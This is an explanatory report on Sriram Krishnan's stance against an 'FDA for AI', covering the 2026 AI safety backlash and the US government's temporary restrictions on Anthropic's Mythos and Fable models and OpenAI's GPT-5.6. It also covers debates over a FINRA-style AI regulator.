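A much bigger fight began in September 2026, more than two months after Krishnan left government. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. The post had 159 million views within days. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) credited it with making the risk of human extinction a central topic of conversation.

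Fortune (2026) argued that the timing helped. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton quit his job and warned about AI in May 2023, data centres weren't yet a political issue and there was no public backlash against AI to strengthen support for his warning. By 2026, senators as far apart politically as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz were willing to discuss the danger.

A counterattack on AI safety advocates followed almost at once. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the counterattack. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine surged after Coxon resigned and Amodei published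 an essay calling for companies to pace AI development.

Johnston concluded that accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups had produced and amplified much of the backlash. He named the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, and Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's former firm. He also found that people with no known industry ties had posted heavily, as had a few on the left who dismissed fears about AI as industry hype.

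Johnston's findings show that well-connected accounts took part, but they are weaker evidence of coordination. He looked for accounts that pushed this message, so his sample can't show what share of the criticism came from the industry. People who had never spoken to each other would also have posted more that month, because they were reacting to the same news.

Krishnan linked AI safety to the left in his October 2025 post, 11 months before the backlash. But Johnston does not name him among the most vocal people and groups, and Krishnan has no known post about Coxon.

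## The dispute with journalists over regulation, and how the press reports his posts

Krishnan made his best-known statement about regulation to the *Financial Times*, not on X. On 3 July 2026, three days after he left the White House, he told the newspaper, "There will not be an FDA for AI." The FDA (Food and Drug Administration) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States, and some people want a regulator to license AI models in the same way. "That is never, never going to happen under President Trump," Krishnan said, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*.

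Journalists objected on social media. Gerrit De Vynck, a technology reporter, pointed out that the government had restricted Anthropic's Mythos model and was vetting customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Casey Newton compared this unfavourably with the FDA, which is at least relatively transparent.

### Krishnan's reasons

Krishnan told the *Financial Times* that AI would progress more slowly if companies needed "a team of lawyers" to get each model past a central agency. He called this "sand in the gears". He said the administration had opposed red tape from the start and was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", a line he later credited to a post by Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

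He explained himself at more length on 28 July, in Law Disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*. It was a friendly setting, since John Quinn's law firm represents Andreessen Horowitz. Krishnan mainly argued that regulators in other industries had been disastrously slow. He said, incorrectly, that no nuclear reactor had been approved in the more than thirty years before Trump's current term. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, and both were running by 2024. But approvals were rare enough that his general point still holds.

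He also complained about bureaucracy at the FDA, without giving an example. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in the newsletter Out of Control, describes the case of the heart drug propranolol. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The newsletter cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Delaying a useful AI model could also do harm, and the people harmed might never know. An argument for requiring approval is that people can't opt out of a cyberattack on the power grid the way a patient can refuse a drug. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Hinton supported an approval system in October 2026.

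Krishnan also objected to state laws. He didn't want start-ups to have to hire lawyers to launch a model under 50 sets of rules, or New York and California to decide how the whole country acts. While travelling in Europe that summer, he couldn't use Meta's AI model, Muse Spark, and he said Meta had given up on launching it there because the rules were too complicated. He wanted Congress to pass one national law covering what he called the four Cs: creators, communities near data centres, children and censorship.

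His example of a bad state law was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Krishnan said it would have made open models illegal in practice, because chief executives would have faced personal criminal liability. This was badly exaggerated, since the bill didn't ban open models, and legislators had replaced its threat of perjury charges with civil penalties before it reached Newsom. A patchwork of state laws is an argument for a single national rule, but it has no bearing on whether that rule should include a licensing regulator.

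Krishnan accepted that AI could be dangerous. He thought the best protection was usually more technology, and that the government should step in only for the few models with exceptional abilities in areas such as hacking. He told Quinn that the government could reject red tape and still act when a model threatened national infrastructure.

### What the government did to Mythos and GPT-5.6

Anthropic's Mythos model is good at finding security flaws in software, which helps both people who fix them and people who exploit them. When Anthropic announced it in April 2026, only selected organizations could use it. Krishnan said the administration had already known about the model for a week or two. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, still only for vetted companies, and Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards.

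Anthropic received the order against the two models at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it.

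Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and said the technique had found only a few minor flaws, all already known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Masnick (2026) reported on the blog Techdirt that the tip had come from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. He also mocked the venture capitalists who had accused Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models but cheered when Trump did it.

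The Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July, less than three weeks after imposing them. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department still hadn't told Anthropic why it had imposed them.

Krishnan, citing Sacks, told Quinn that the government had felt "caught by surprise" and wanted time to protect critical systems. He recalled the vice president asking, reasonably, who would protect a water treatment plant in Indiana that had little money for security. But Anthropic said it had spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others, so the model itself can hardly have surprised the government, though the jailbreak may have. Krishnan also said the aim was for "the good guys" to find and fix weaknesses before attackers did, but the order took Mythos 5 away from the vetted companies that could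 have used it to do that.

OpenAI's turn came two weeks later, in late June, when it gave GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners, all approved by the US government, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). Trump's executive order of 2 June had asked only for voluntary testing, and Washenko (2026) wrote "So much for voluntary review" in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*.

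Stan (2026) reported on 8 July, in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, that the Commerce Department had cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release. So OpenAI was still waiting for the department's approval when Krishnan ruled out an agency that approves AI models.

### Is this consistent with opposing a licensing regulator?

Taken literally, Krishnan's statement is consistent with both interventions. He ruled out a standing agency that every developer would have to apply to, with months of paperwork, and neither intervention created one. Both ended within weeks, and most AI models were never subject to the process. A government can also oppose routine licensing and still use emergency powers when it thinks something dangerous is about to happen.

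The emergency defence is more convincing for Mythos than for GPT-5.6. By late June the government was holding back a second company's model, this time before its general release. It did so under an executive order that also applied to future models, so the restrictions are starting to look like a regular procedure rather than an emergency response.

Krishnan's objections to a regulator also apply to what the government did, because officials who choose which 20 customers get the most powerful new model are picking winners at the other customers' expense. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality.

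Newton's point about transparency is the hardest for Krishnan to answer. When the FDA turns down a drug, it has to tell the company what was wrong with the application. Anthropic got a letter with no details, and outsiders have only the company's account of how minor the jailbreak was. Anthropic has an interest in calling it minor, but the government hasn't published a different account. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

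Dean Ball told Lawfare that the executive branch had no clear legal authority to require vetting before release. A voluntary scheme avoids that problem only if companies can refuse in practice. OpenAI was deciding whether to cooperate two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to take its best models offline.

Quinn asked Krishnan whether the government could block a model under the new scheme. Krishnan called the question "theoretical and moot", because the companies and the government shared goals and worked well together. Six weeks earlier, the government had issued an order that took two models off the market. Cooperation may have been good since then, but a voluntary scheme still needs to settle what happens when a company and the government disagree.

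### How long "never" might last

The administration was less united than Krishnan made it sound. Out of Control reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had said the administration was considering requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug".

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body that the federal government would supervise. He modeled it on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. Days later, according to Lawfare, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a similar independent AI regulator, and that Wiles was reviewing it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, wrote that the idea was gaining momentum but asked whether it was a good one. According to the Council on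 Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the industry and the administration could soon converge on it.

Krishnan told Quinn that Hassabis had made "a wonderful proposal". He compared it to the movie rating system, which Hollywood set up so that the government wouldn't have to watch every film. He liked that AI companies had the talent and the computers to do the checking themselves. He was much more suspicious of international regulation, which he thought would give foreign bureaucrats control of American AI.

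The film comparison makes the plan sound milder than it is. A studio can release a film without a rating, but a brokerage firm generally can't do business with the public unless it belongs to FINRA. An AI regulator with that power would in effect license AI companies, even if the industry ran it. Krishnan could reasonably reply that industry experts would work faster than civil servants, but that is an argument for a better regulator, and he had told the *Financial Times* there wouldn't be a regulator.

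The US government still opposed an "FDA for AI" after Krishnan left. At a G20 session reported on 1 September, Sacks said such a system would be "a disaster", according to IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026). He argued that medicines can take years to win approval, while AI companies release new models every two months.

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed bills to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Krishnan's prediction has held so far, though it was only about Trump, who would have to sign any such bill unless Congress overrode his veto.

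Public opinion is moving against Krishnan's side. The *Financial Times* cited findings from the research group Data Center Watch that most Americans support tough AI regulation and that local opposition halted at least 75 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Some people in Washington told the paper that the administration's enthusiasm for deregulation had contributed to the backlash.

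### How outlets use his words

Krishnan has no known posts disputing a news report or answering a reporter by name, and no known reply to De Vynck or Newton. He came closest to answering in his conversation with Quinn, more than three weeks later. So although he argued with journalists' views, nothing suggests that he regularly argued with journalists on X.

News outlets tend to treat Krishnan's statements as official. That was reasonable when Reuters based its story about his resignation on his post, since he was announcing his own departure. It was less reasonable after the *Financial Times* interview. *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026) attributed Krishnan's prediction to the president and presented it as the administration making its position "clearer than ever". Krishnan had already left the administration and told Quinn that he no longer spoke for it.

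Critics use Krishnan's words as evidence against him, but they don't rely much on his X posts. The Revolving Door Project's profile of him, published in August 2026 in a series called "AI Villains", draws mainly on speeches, interviews and his career. It quotes his post celebrating the order against state AI laws, but introduces it only as something he "later said", so a reader wouldn't know it came from X.

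The profile lists the millions of dollars that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave to a pro-Trump group and a crypto group while Krishnan was a partner at their firm. This is useful background on his colleagues, but it doesn't show that the donations shaped his views or got him the job. The profile is more informative about results. Krishnan attended the September 2025 signing of a technology deal with Britain, which came with a pledge by American firms to invest more than $40 billion there. By December the United States had told Britain it was pausing its commitments, complaining about trade barriers that included food safety rules and digital taxes.

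In July 2026 Krishnan returned to blogging with a post called "Back to writing". That month he gave Quinn only a vague idea of his plans, saying he wanted to keep helping America win on AI and that the next 18 months to two years would be critical.
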